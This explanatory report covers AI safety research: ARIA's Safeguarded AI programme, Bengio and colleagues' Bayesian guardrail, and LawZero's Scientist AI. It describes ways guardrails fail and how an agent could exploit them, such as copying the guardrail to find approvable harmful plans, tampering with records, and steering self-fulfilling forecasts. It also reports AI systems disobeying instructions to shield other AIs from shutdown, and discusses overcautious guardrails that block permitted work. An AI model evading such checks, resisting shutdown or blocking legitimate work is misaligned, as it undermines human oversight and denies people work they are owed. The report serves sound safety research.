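Dalrymple gave each of the programme's three technical areas a common objection to disprove. The tools area would build a language and software for world models, specifications and proofs, to answer the objection that safety in the real world can't be formally specified. The machine-learning area would show that a provably safe controller can also outperform ordinary ones. The applications area would get an organisation to use such a controller.

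In addition to grants for mathematical theory, ARIA planned to spend £14.2 million on the software and its user interfaces, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. It set aside £5.4 million for a first phase of applications and £8.4 million for a second (ARIA, 2024).

For the programme's machine-learning area, ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered £18 million to a single nonprofit that would keep frontier AI inside a secure facility and use it to produce narrower systems with guarantees. Companies and universities could not host the work directly, but they could set up a separate nonprofit to do so. Dalrymple wanted the work kept secret because he expected successful results to make AI less prone to accidents but also easier to misuse.

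The programme had the political aim of persuading the countries and companies developing AI to use superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees. Dalrymple concluded from a simple game-theoretic model that they would agree to this only if the research took less than 15 years and such systems provided more than 5 percent of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way. He put the prevailing estimates at 30 years and 3 percent, and hoped that a successful programme would shift them to 13 years and 6 percent.

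### What the application teams did

Nine teams took part in the first phase of applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford project concerned AI that runs business processes. It used PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities in models of systems that behave partly at random. A team could use such a tool to bound the probability that a payment goes out without approval, for example. Another Oxford project, SAGEflex, dealt with the electricity grid, where a team might bound the probability of overloading a power line.

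ARIA has reported more about SAILS, a project led by the start-up HASH on supply chains for medicines. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and identified the most promising uses for safeguarded AI. The team is now working with industrial partners to build and test systems. The reported results do not include any bounds, such as one on the probability that a hospital runs out of a drug.

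In the first phase, teams were supposed to gather requirements and draft models by hand while others built the tools. Deployment was left to the second phase, which would have chosen two to four applications in July 2026 and put them into use, at least as pilots, by the end of 2027. ARIA cancelled that phase, so the programme has not tested its central claim that a gatekeeper can make AI both safe and useful in a real deployment.

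### Why ARIA changed course

Applications to run the machine-learning nonprofit were due on 1 October 2025. Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably reject every applicant. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, Dalrymple quickly agreed, and the chief executive approved. That November, Dalrymple explained to ARIA that each new frontier model over the year before the decision had been more capable than he expected, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable than when the programme began.

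The reasoning applies to some of the cancelled work better than the rest. The nonprofit was supposed to develop AI that writes world models, reasons about them, proves that systems are safe and trains controllers that are easy to verify. AI developers have since made great progress on proofs without ARIA's help. But they have much less commercial reason to train grid controllers with certified limits on harm. AI was also still poor at writing world models in 2026, as the tests by Djaffal and colleagues showed.

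In 2026 ARIA also moved the demonstrations from physical systems, such as grids, to cybersecurity. The demonstrations were originally meant to show a much less risky way of deploying AI than giving people a general-purpose chatbot. This plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA wrote that events had proved this false. A provably safe grid controller gives little protection if attackers can use a different AI to break into the grid's computers.

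Dalrymple then became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, took over as director. In May 2026, in version 2.0 of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann wrote that another reason for the change was that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

| | First thesis, 2024 | Version 2.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers | A society that is harder to damage, thanks to cheap formal modelling and verification |
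| Tools | A platform for world models, specifications and proofs | A broader kit that also covers software and hardware, built for large numbers of AI agents |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one secure nonprofit | Cancelled, with the money moved to tools |
| Applications | Grids, supply chains, clinical trials and other physical or business systems | Cybersecurity first, physical systems later |
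| End date | End of 2027 | End of 2027 |

Much of the formal ambition remains. Ammann still wants specifications that limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, and describes physical systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, 15 of them still active. One of the active projects extends supermartingale certificates, the method behind the drone proof, to specifications in temporal logic.

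The tools now have to serve AI agents more than people. Ammann wants a database that many agents can work on at once and that accepts a theorem only after checking its proof, so that one agent can build on another's result without having to trust that agent. She expects people to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, because any remaining mistakes will mostly be there.

ARIA has stopped trying to build a complete gatekeeper by 2027 and dropped the plan to make gatekeepers the accepted way of deploying powerful AI. The change provides little evidence about whether the design would have worked, because nobody built a complete gatekeeper.

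### What verified software can guarantee

ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, with goals ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Under the call for proposals, teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate red team attacks what they produce. In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems now use the internet to send messages that used to travel along dedicated wires.

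There is good evidence that verified software can resist attack. Between 2012 and 2017, the US defence research agency DARPA's HACMS programme built verified flight-control software, including software for a crewed helicopter, that expert attackers could not break. Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, led the programme. The obstacle has been the labour that verification takes. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann notes that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. But earlier in 2026, a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite the compression library zlib in the language Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

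The zlib theorem shows why software is a good place to start. The specification, S, is one sentence that nobody disputes, and the world model, M, needs to include almost nothing outside the computer. Similarly, a proof about a firewall can cover every possible message, so the designers don't have to predict what an attacker will send or whether the attacker is a person or an AI.

For the same reason, such a proof establishes little about harm in the world. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers can get into a water company through its network connection, a stolen password or a dishonest employee, and that each route independently gives them a 10 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. If a verified firewall closes the first route completely, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. The company is safer, but to guarantee a low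 overall risk it would need a model of passwords, employees and any routes it has missed.

The projects on containing AI agents come closer to the original goal. A proof that an agent can't reach the internet from its container limits one of the agent's effects, regardless of its goals. The proof doesn't cover what the agent does through the channels people leave open. It could still give users bad advice or code with a hidden flaw.

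So most of the cybersecurity work has a different goal from the first thesis. A gatekeeper was meant to stop the AI it governs from doing harm, while a verified firewall protects its owner from other people's AI. The second goal may well be more urgent, and it does not need the world's AI developers to cooperate. It is also a step towards the first, because a gatekeeper needs secure computers and proofs that are easy to produce. But a verified firewall does little to help with the harder steps, which are modelling physical systems and people and agreeing on what counts as harm. Ammann plans to move on to embedded devices and then to physical systems such as energy and transport, but leaves open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year.

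### Dalrymple's later view

Dalrymple still believes in the technical route but no longer thinks it can prevent dangerous AI. In 2022 he predicted that the work would take five to ten years. After stepping down as director, he said in *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that this timeline now seems too slow because the method would already have to be ready. He also considers a general slowdown politically unworkable, mainly because China is trying to make its own advanced chip-making machines and has reason to think it will succeed.

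He did describe how the method could work if the world had time. People would keep a superintelligent AI in a secure box and give it only problems with a single correct answer. If they asked for a face mask with a certain cost, weight and efficiency, many designs would qualify, and a hostile AI could choose one with a hidden message in it. They would add perhaps 50 tie-breakers, such as the smoothest shape, until only one design was left. The AI would have to prove that its answer was that design, so it could only give the right answer or refuse.

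This prevents the AI from exploiting a gap in S, but the gap remains. If the engineers forget to rule out a toxic material, the one correct design may be toxic. Dalrymple guesses that tasks suited to this approach generate 5 to 12 percent of GDP. In his game-theoretic model, cooperation required more than 5 percent of the value of unrestricted AI. The two measures differ, but comparing them suggests that the economic case for cooperation could be marginal even if the technology worked.

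Dalrymple also answers the objection that nobody can model the world well enough. His model would be a set of scientific assumptions rather than a forecast of events. An AI could use these assumptions to prove a claim, such as that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1 percent. The proof might be too complicated for people to follow, but thousands of scientists could audit the assumptions. He thinks science already has the right theories at the scale of human infrastructure. That is plausible for the physics of a power grid but less plausible for the behavior of the people who use it.

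So far this part of the programme has produced mainly theory. When interviewed, Dalrymple expected a several-hundred-page document setting out the mathematics in September 2026, and useful tools by the end of 2027. Programmers had started work on Kolm, a database that checks proofs piece by piece as many contributors build them. It should eventually be able to exchange results with Lean.

Dalrymple now expects the main users to be AI systems that are already well disposed towards people. They could use proofs to show one another that their software is reliable, and so cooperate against hostile AI. This depends on such systems being common, which he has become much more optimistic about. In January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, and he has since put it below 5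 percent. The same month, he told the Guardian that the world "may not have time" to prepare for the risks of advanced AI (Milmo 2026, *Humanity 'may not have time' to prepare for risks posed by AI*).

The approach in the first thesis was meant to work even if the AI was hostile. Dalrymple's new plan needs a good deal of AI to be aligned before the proofs are useful. Ammann does not go that far. Her tools are supposed to work without blind trust in the AI, but she accepts that how much they achieve will depend on how aligned and reliable it is. A checker can reject a false proof from a hostile AI, but it can't make the AI look for a true one or report a gap it has noticed in S.

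## Blocking risky actions with a Bayesian guardrail

A gatekeeper needs a proof before an AI system starts work. A guardrail instead estimates the risk of each action just before the system takes it, and blocks the action if the risk is too high. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024; conference paper 2025), by Bengio, Michael Cohen, Nikolay Malkin and four co-authors, works out how such a guardrail could bound the true risk even though nobody knows which theory of the world is true.

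They compare the problem to a committee of experts whose theories all fit the data. One expert is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the expert who correctly foresees a disaster may be outvoted. If it always goes by its most worried member, its estimate of the risk can never be lower than the right expert's. But then a single crank could veto every action, so the guardrail has to ignore theories that the evidence has made too implausible.

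### Two ways to choose a pessimistic theory

The product rule multiplies each theory's posterior by that theory's predicted probability of harm. The guardrail then uses the prediction of the theory with the highest product.

Under the list rule, the guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and lists the plausible ones. A theory is on the list if its posterior is at least a fraction α (alpha) of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm that any theory on the list predicts. Designers choose α, and a lower α makes the list longer.

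Suppose a customer orders an unfamiliar DNA fragment, and the guardrail is considering three theories about it (the figures are made up):

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted probability of harm | Product | Share of combined posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 1 |
| Slightly risky | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 | 0.09 |
| Toxin | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.01 |

The products add up to an average prediction of about 1.1 percent. The product rule picks the toxin theory and puts the risk at 90 percent. The list rule also gives 90 percent if α is 0.01 or less. If α is 0.05, the toxin theory drops off the list and the estimate falls to 1 percent, slightly below the average, so the list rule is not always more cautious than averaging.

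If the guardrail blocks any action with a probability of harm above 5 percent, whether it blocks the order depends only on whether a theory that is 99 percent likely to be wrong still counts as plausible.

### Why the product rule works with independent data

The guarantee for the product rule assumes that observations are drawn independently from the same distribution. It also assumes that the set of theories is countable and that each theory predicts a different distribution of observations. Most importantly, the set must include the true theory, with a prior probability above zero.

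Under these conditions, evidence for the true theory accumulates. Suppose a laboratory test comes back positive half the time, as the true theory predicts, while a rival theory predicts 60 percent. A single result barely separates the two, but if they start out equally likely, the odds after 1,000 results typically favour the true theory by hundreds of millions to one.

Eventually the true theory has the highest posterior and keeps it. From then on, the product rule cannot underestimate the risk, because the theory it picks has a product at least as high as the true theory's but a posterior no higher. Its predicted probability of harm must therefore be at least as high as the true theory's.

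Designers cannot tell from the theorem when that point arrives. Estimating how quickly the posterior converges takes further assumptions. The data will also rarely be independent, because an agent's actions affect what it observes next.

### Why the list rule works with any data

The list rule does not need independent data, and its guarantee applies from the first step, but the true theory must still have a positive prior.

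Like the drone proof, this one uses a supermartingale, a quantity that never rises on average. Here that quantity is 1 divided by the true theory's posterior. Misleading data can therefore lower the posterior, but a large fall is unlikely. For any small number δ, the chance that the posterior ever drops below δ times the prior is at most δ. For example, if the prior is 10 percent and δ is 5 percent, the posterior has at least a 95 percent chance of never falling below 0.5 percent.

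Designers can use this to keep the true theory on the list. If

α < δ × P(true theory)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is on the list at every step. The highest prediction on the list is then at least as high as the true probability of harm, for every action the agent could propose. In the example, α has to be below 0.005, so the toxin theory is on the list and the guardrail blocks the order.

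The result also limits the risk over a whole run. If the guardrail blocks every action whose estimated risk is above a threshold C, then over n actions

P(any harm) ≤ δ + n × C

With δ at 1 percent, C at one in a million and 1,000 actions, the limit is 1.1 percent. One percentage point of that is δ, the chance that the true theory drops off the list. To lower the limit to one in a million, designers would need δ below one in a million, and therefore α below a millionth of the true theory's prior. They would also have to know roughly how small that prior is without knowing which theory is true.

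### The exploding bandit

The researchers tested both rules on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. Each of the ten arms had ten yes-or-no features. A hidden pattern determined which features added to the payout, and every payout also included random noise. The agent started by treating all 1,024 possible patterns as equally likely, updated their probabilities after each payout, and favoured the arms it expected to pay most.

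If a single payout exceeded a certain limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The best-paying arms were therefore also the most dangerous, which imitates a company whose profits conflict with safety. An episode also ended after 25 turns or if the guardrail rejected every arm.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* reports results over 10,000 episodes for the two rules, a guardrail that used the average prediction, and a "cheating" guardrail that knew the hidden pattern:

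| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| Cheating | Almost no explosions when the threshold C was low enough, but many at 10 percent |
| Average | No explosions at low thresholds, but frequent ones at higher thresholds, and generally less reward than cheating |
| List rule, α near 0 | Few explosions and little reward, because it rejected almost every arm |
| List rule, α near 1 | Frequent explosions, because it rarely rejected an arm |
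| List rule, middling α | Similar to the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Product rule | About as cautious as the list rule with a low α |

Even with perfect knowledge of the world, the cheating guardrail failed with a 10 percent threshold because it judged each turn separately. If every arm the agent pulls has a 10 percent chance of exploding, the chance of at least one explosion within 25 turns is 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93 percent. The threshold has to be stricter when the agent takes more actions.

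The experiment gives little reason to prefer the list rule to simple averaging. The list rule was more cautious when α was low, but designers can also make an averaging guardrail more cautious by lowering its threshold. The list rule adds the theorem's guarantee, but in this experiment that guarantee applies only when α is below 1/1,024, the prior of the true pattern.

At higher values of α, the list rule still overestimated the risk far more often than the theorem required, but mostly for the safer arms. When an arm had a 50 percent chance of exploding and α was large, the rule usually underestimated the risk.

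These were also ideal conditions. The true pattern was always among the 1,024 candidates, and the computer could calculate every posterior exactly.

### If the true theory is missing

Both guarantees fail if the true theory has a prior of zero. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories considered are that it lands heads 60 percent of the time or 40 percent of the time. As the tosses accumulate, the posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other. If one theory implies that an action is safe and the other that it is deadly, a guardrail that has to choose between them can repeatedly give wrong answers with high confidence.

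*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a 2026 note that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its ban on machine-written text, argues that this makes the guarantee circular. To know that the true theory is included, designers would have to check that their theories describe the world well enough to predict harm. If they could do that, they would already have solved most of the problem the guardrail was meant to solve.

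The objection is sound for a short, handmade set of theories, but one reply is to start from a prior so broad that it leaves out almost nothing. In the 2026 work on Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues give some weight to every theory that people can express in language, mathematics or computer code, and argue that this covers every known scientific model. Designers then only have to assume that such a description of the world exists, not find it. Finite programs can also be numbered one by one, as the theorems require.

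When the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the posterior still concentrates on the theories that best predict the observations. The note's further claim that the guarantee has no fallback at all in this case is therefore slightly too strong. But this fallback does not restore the bound on harm, because a theory can predict everyday observations very well and still be badly wrong about a rare disaster.

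### How caution can block everything

A very broad prior has a major drawback, because it gives each theory so little weight. If every extra bit of a program's length halves its prior, a theory that takes 100 bits to write down has a prior of roughly one in 10^30. A hundred bits is only about a dozen characters of text, and a true theory of the world would be far longer. With δ at 5 percent, α would have to be below 4 × 10^−32, so the list could include almost any theory.

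More data eliminates theories that predict past observations badly, but some theories that predict disaster fit those observations perfectly. Under one such theory, the world works exactly as the true theory describes until the next DNA order, and from then on every strand is deadly. Past observations can't distinguish the two, so if this theory takes ten more bits to write down, it keeps about a thousandth of the true theory's weight, which is far more than α. The guardrail then blocks the next order. If someone overrides it and nothing bad happens, that theory is eliminated, but a version with a slightly later date takes its place.

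So with a prior over all programs, settings strict enough for the guarantee could block every action. Designers can avoid this by ruling out such theories in advance or choosing a higher α. Either way, the note's objection still applies in a different form, because designers have to judge which dangers are too far-fetched to consider, and the theorem's guarantee no longer holds if they are wrong.

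Researchers have suggested giving the agent a mentor to reduce excessive caution. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies an idealised agent that chooses whatever works best in the worst case over a set of world models. When unsure, it can defer to a mentor, such as a person or an existing policy known to be safe. They proved that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor while deferring less and less often. A sufficiently pessimistic agent also has a high probability of never causing an unprecedented event. This protects against disasters nobody thought to specify, but presumably also rules out welcome novelties, such as a new kind of drug, unless the mentor tries them first.

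Any guardrail that has to catch everything will be overcautious to some degree. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers language models that can produce any finite text. It proves that a guard can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. For many policies about what a program does when run, no such algorithm exists, so a guard that blocks every forbidden program must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

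The theorem doesn't show that such mistakes are common in practice, and it doesn't rule out the Bayesian guardrail, which tolerates some probability of harm. For agents, a monitor that watches the program run and can stop each action before it happens can still exactly enforce a ban on particular actions, such as opening a network connection.

Amer and colleagues add that blocking too much can be dangerous. A guardrail that blocks information about a pathogen may also block a warning that hospitals need, or evidence that the guardrail's own rules are flawed.

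### The later design

Bengio and colleagues' more recent guardrail uses the predictor's overall estimate of harm, which approximates the average over all theories, instead of searching for a pessimistic theory. It compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds the answer, and blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the odds by more than a set factor. The designers set this factor low enough to allow for errors in the estimate.

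This limits the influence of a far-fetched theory. A theory with a posterior of 0.1 percent can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the average, whereas under the list rule it could raise the estimate to 100 percent. That addition may still be enough to block an answer. If the risk from withholding is one in a million, adding 0.1 percentage points multiplies the odds about a thousandfold.

In exchange, the later design gives up the earlier bound on the true probability of harm. Its safety argument measures harm by the posterior, so if the data make the posterior probability of a danger too low, the argument's estimate of harm is also too low. In the DNA example, the average risk is about 1.1 percent even if the toxin theory is true and the real risk is 90 percent.

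Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose the guardrail lets each answer multiply the odds of harm by 1.1. If the increases compound, 100 answers multiply the odds by almost 14,000, which raises a one-in-a-million risk to about 1.4 percent. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers, but leave the details to future work.

### Where the harm estimates come from

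The theorems take the probability of harm under each theory as given. They hold for any yes-or-no definition of harm, so any flaw in the definition carries over to the guardrail. The guardrail also needs data that are informative about harm, and the researchers leave the problem of producing such data to future work.

Even good data usually record reports of harm rather than harm itself. Suppose a synthesiser's guardrail learns from a database of incidents. One theory predicts when harm happens, and another predicts when an incident appears in the database. While the database is accurate, both theories fit it equally well, so more data cannot show which one is right. If somebody deletes an incident, the data then favour the theory about the database, even though the guardrail needs the one that predicts harm.

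An agent could exploit this by tampering with the records. The list rule offers some protection, because with a low enough α, both theories are very likely to stay on the list while the records are accurate. If the theory about real harm counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt, but the guarantee no longer applies once an attempt succeeds.

### Approximating the posterior

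The "oracle" in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* is something that can supply the correct posterior, which nobody can calculate for a realistic set of theories. In a forum post about the paper, co-author Matt MacDermott agreed that obtaining the oracle is the hard part and described the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety. Scientist AI is an attempt to train a neural network to estimate the posterior honestly.

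The list rule is harder to approximate than the average because it depends on finding every plausible theory, even those with low posteriors. If a computer samples 100 theories according to their posteriors in the DNA example, it has a 37 percent chance of missing the toxin theory. When it does, the estimated risk falls from 90 percent to 1 percent or less. With 500 samples, the chance of missing the toxin theory is under 1 percent, but the computer would still almost certainly miss a theory with a posterior of one in a million.

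More computing power should improve these estimates, and Bengio pointed out in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024) that this does not require more data. Most scenarios of AI catastrophe get worse as AI becomes more powerful, so a guardrail that improves with computing power has an advantage, but only if it improves faster than the agent it has to control.

### Agents that search for mistakes

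If the guardrail could apply the list rule exactly and the true theory were on the list, it would never underestimate the risk of an action. An agent could not find an action whose risk was underestimated, even if the agent were a hostile superintelligence searching through billions of them.

An approximate guardrail loses this protection. Suppose it wrongly approves one in 10,000 harmful plans. An agent that submits harmful plans at random has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one approved in 10,000 attempts. Allowing only 100 attempts cuts the chance to 1 percent. But if the agent can copy the guardrail, or predict its decisions well enough, it can search in private and submit only a plan that will pass.

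This can happen even if the agent isn't hostile. If developers train it to earn money and reject every plan that the guardrail blocks, training will favour profitable plans that the guardrail approves, including any that it approves by mistake. Neural networks are vulnerable to inputs designed to fool them, and the researchers list this as an unsolved problem. A larger safety margin would catch plans whose risk the guardrail slightly underestimates, but not a deadly plan that it rates as completely safe.

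## Training a predictor that has no goals

A guardrail needs honest estimates of harm. If the network that supplies them had goals of its own, it could understate the risk of any action that served those goals, and a stricter threshold would not help much. Scientist AI's training is meant to produce a network with no goals of its own.

### Three elements of agency

LawZero starts from an analysis of what makes a system an agent. There are three elements, according to Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, and a system can have more or less of each:

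- **Affordances** are the actions open to the system. A weighing scale can only show a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
- **Goal-directedness** is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it because it prefers winning to losing.
- **Intelligence** is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

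*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that an AI needs intelligence, affordances (ways to act on the world) and goals to cause the disasters the paper describes. LawZero wants to keep the intelligence, restrict the affordances and remove the goals as far as possible.

Restricting the affordances can provide only part of the safety, because a system that outputs only probabilities still affects the world if people act on them. Most of the safety therefore has to come from the lack of goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that a system needs some lasting state to keep track of a goal, and the later design gives the Predictor no memory between questions. But training could still store a goal in the network's weights, which stay the same for every question.

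In a 2026 interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio named two sources of unintended goals in today's models: training first to imitate human text, which is full of human aims, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards results. Bengio suspects that imitation matters more than people think. Some AI systems have disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from being shut down, which is hard to explain as a way of earning reward but is a very human thing to do. Scientist AI changes the training data to address the first source and the training process to address the second.

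### Rewriting text as claims

LawZero plans to use much the same text as other developers, but to turn every record into a true statement. If a seller writes "this DNA fragment is harmless", the dataset records that this seller wrote those words, along with the date and place. That record is true even if the fragment is deadly. LawZero uses a separate factual form for statements about the world itself. This form is only for direct measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has run, and proved theorems, and everything else counts as a claim.

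Fornasiere and colleagues imagine someone flooding the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat it, while the Predictor would mainly learn more about the people who write such things. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Bengio, objected that current models mostly reject conspiracy theories. Bengio agreed, but said they still pick up mistaken beliefs that most people share.

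The factual form mainly gives people a way to ask questions. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the truth of a theorem hardly matters to someone asking about psychology. But the network learns from theorems and program outputs how stating that something is true differs from reporting that someone said it. People can then use the factual form to ask about politics or human intentions, where the data are almost all claims.

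The network has to generalise a long way, so it could learn a slightly different meaning for "X is true", such as "experts would agree that X", which fits most of the same data. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to settle on real facts because one fact can explain many observations. For example, a compound's toxicity explains both the reports from ten laboratories and the deaths of the people who swallowed it. This argument is convincing where measurements could prove the experts wrong, but much weaker where everyone shares a mistake that nothing has exposed. When asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named this kind of drift in meaning and said he could not completely rule it out (*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, 2025).

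Bengio and colleagues state what the rewriting must achieve, but nobody has published a finished method for it. The boundary between facts and claims is also still unclear. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement. By the rule on the same page, it should be a claim because it is neither a direct measurement nor a theorem. Bengio thinks that a small percentage of errors would make little difference. That is plausible if the errors are scattered, but not if they are all in the same direction, because the Predictor treats statements in the factual form as certain.

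### From a question to an answer

In LawZero's example, the Predictor receives the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns a probability of 5 percent. Training starts from random weights instead of an existing language model, and minimises a loss that reaches zero only if every answer equals the Bayesian posterior.

Most of the data are claims, so training has to connect claims with facts. A second trained model, the Explainer, does this by proposing hidden causes, which are unobserved statements that might explain a record. When a record is of somebody claiming X, the Explainer has to include X itself among the possible causes, and the Predictor has to assign X a probability.

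Suppose the seller's fragment has a 90 percent chance of being harmless before anyone reads the advertisement. The seller describes 95 percent of harmless fragments as harmless, but also 60 percent of harmful ones (the figures are made up). By Bayes' rule, the probability that the fragment is harmless, given the claim, is

0.9 × 0.95 / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.93

The claim raises the probability by only about 3 percentage points, because the seller would probably have made it anyway. A model trained to imitate sellers would learn to write that fragments are harmless.

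The Explainer also helps the finished system reason in steps. If someone asks whether a strand will make people ill, the Explainer might propose the hidden statement "the strand codes for a toxin". Suppose the Predictor gives that statement a probability of 20 percent, and puts the chance of illness at 90 percent if it is true and 1 percent if it is false. The overall chance of illness is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 19 percent. In practice the system would average over several sets of hidden statements. People could read these statements to see where the answer came from.

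Fornasiere and colleagues describe a similar component, called the generator, and argue that it does not have to be trustworthy because the Predictor assesses whatever it proposes. They compare this to checking a proof from an untrusted source. The comparison overstates the Predictor's reliability, since a sound proof checker never accepts a false proof, whereas a neural network can give a bad argument a high probability. The Explainer could also mislead by never proposing the hidden cause that mattered.

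The last component, the Scaffold, is code that people can read and audit. It runs the guardrail's check on the harm event, H, before it releases an answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that they would and a 30 percent chance that releasing that 55 percent figure would lead to harm, so the Scaffold withholds the answer.

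### Training without regard to consequences

In consequence-invariant training, nothing may favour a candidate model because of the effects its answers would have once released. This rules out reinforcement learning from results in the world, and also some practices that look harmless. Suppose a company trains two traffic forecasters that fit past data equally well, releases both for a month and keeps the more accurate one. That model may have been more accurate because its warnings sent every driver down the same road, which made the traffic easy to predict. The company would then have unintentionally selected a model for its influence on drivers. Under LawZero's rule, it has to choose between the models by how well they fit the fixed dataset.

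The rule also covers imagined consequences. If training rewarded a model for its expected future accuracy, the model could earn more reward by making the world more predictable. Bengio's extreme example is an AI that kills everyone because the world is easier to predict without people.

The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Suppose it is asked how likely a traffic jam on the bridge would be if the system released a certain warning. Training penalises the Predictor if its answer differs from the posterior, but never penalises or rewards it for a jam. The Predictor can therefore learn that a warning would cause a jam without becoming more or less likely to give such warnings.

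However, a predictor could come to steer events even if nobody trains it to. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways this could happen:

1. The model searches internally for predictions that will score well.
2. Something other than ordinary training selects between models, such as competition in the market.
3. The model learns from historical data and then generalises badly to situations where it can influence the outcome.
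4. Developers build powerful models by some method other than gradual adjustment of the weights.

LawZero's rule blocks the second route only within a training run. If customers prefer forecasters whose errors happen to suit them, the market can still select for those errors over several generations of models. Bengio and colleagues address the first and third routes mainly by arguing that dangerous predictors are extremely rare. Their safety theorem is based on the same argument.

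### A random walk that follows the forecast

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically, by swapping possible futures. If two futures share the same past and were equally likely beforehand, training must not favour a predictor that brings about one over a predictor that brings about the other.

They illustrate this with a counter that moves one step left or right along a number line each turn, starting at 0 in the simplest case. The Predictor announces the probability that the counter will move right. Any announced probability between 25 and 75 percent is correct, because announcing it makes it the actual probability.

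Suppose one predictor always announces 50 percent, so the counter is equally likely to rise or fall each turn. Another announces 75 percent whenever the counter is below 10, and 25 percent otherwise. The counter then reaches 10 after 20 turns on average and tends to stay nearby. The second predictor is steering the counter, but all its forecasts are correct, so checking them against the results would not reveal the steering.

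Training that rewarded accuracy after release would even favor this predictor over the one that always announces 50 percent. It makes the counter's moves more predictable, so its average squared error is 0.1875 rather than 0.25. Hudson points out that this problem affects all the standard scoring rules that otherwise reward honest forecasts.

Left and right were equally likely beforehand, so consequence-invariance requires a predictor to treat them as mirror images. Its announcements at 5 and at −5, for example, must add up to 100 percent:

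| Predictor | Chance of moving right at −5 | Chance of moving right at 5 | Passes the mirror test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always announces 50 percent | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Steers towards 10 from everywhere | 75% | 75% | No |
| Steers towards 0 from everywhere | 75% | 25% | Yes |
| Steers towards 10 from the right of 0 and −10 from the left | 25% | 75% | Yes |

The test rules out a predictor that steers towards 10 from every position, but two of the predictors that pass also steer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor with a target at 0 passes because 0 is its own mirror image. In another version of the example, the counter moves round a circle from a random starting point. Every position can then swap places with every other, so an invariant predictor cannot favour any of them.

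The protection therefore depends on how many equally likely alternatives an outcome has. A blackout has no obvious counterpart that is equally likely and harmless. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it. They apply the requirement to the training process, not to the finished Predictor, which will inevitably make some lopsided errors. They accept that it is difficult to test from a system's behaviour whether its training met the requirement.

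### Predictions that change the outcome

Self-fulfilling predictions are a problem even outside such artificial examples. LawZero imagines a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly for Brazil to make sure of it. Similarly, if voters trusted an AI enough to vote for whichever candidate it predicted would win, it could predict a win for either candidate and be right.

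Bengio and colleagues would instead ask the Predictor how likely the event would be if the system released a particular forecast. With the forecast fixed, the question has only one correct answer. The Scaffold then looks for a forecast that would still be correct after its release. If there are several, it chooses between them by a written rule, such as taking the one with the lowest risk of H. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest taking the one that is least committal about the future. Either way, the choice is made by code that people can inspect rather than by the network. But if two election forecasts would each be self-fulfilling, the rule that chooses between them still determines who wins.

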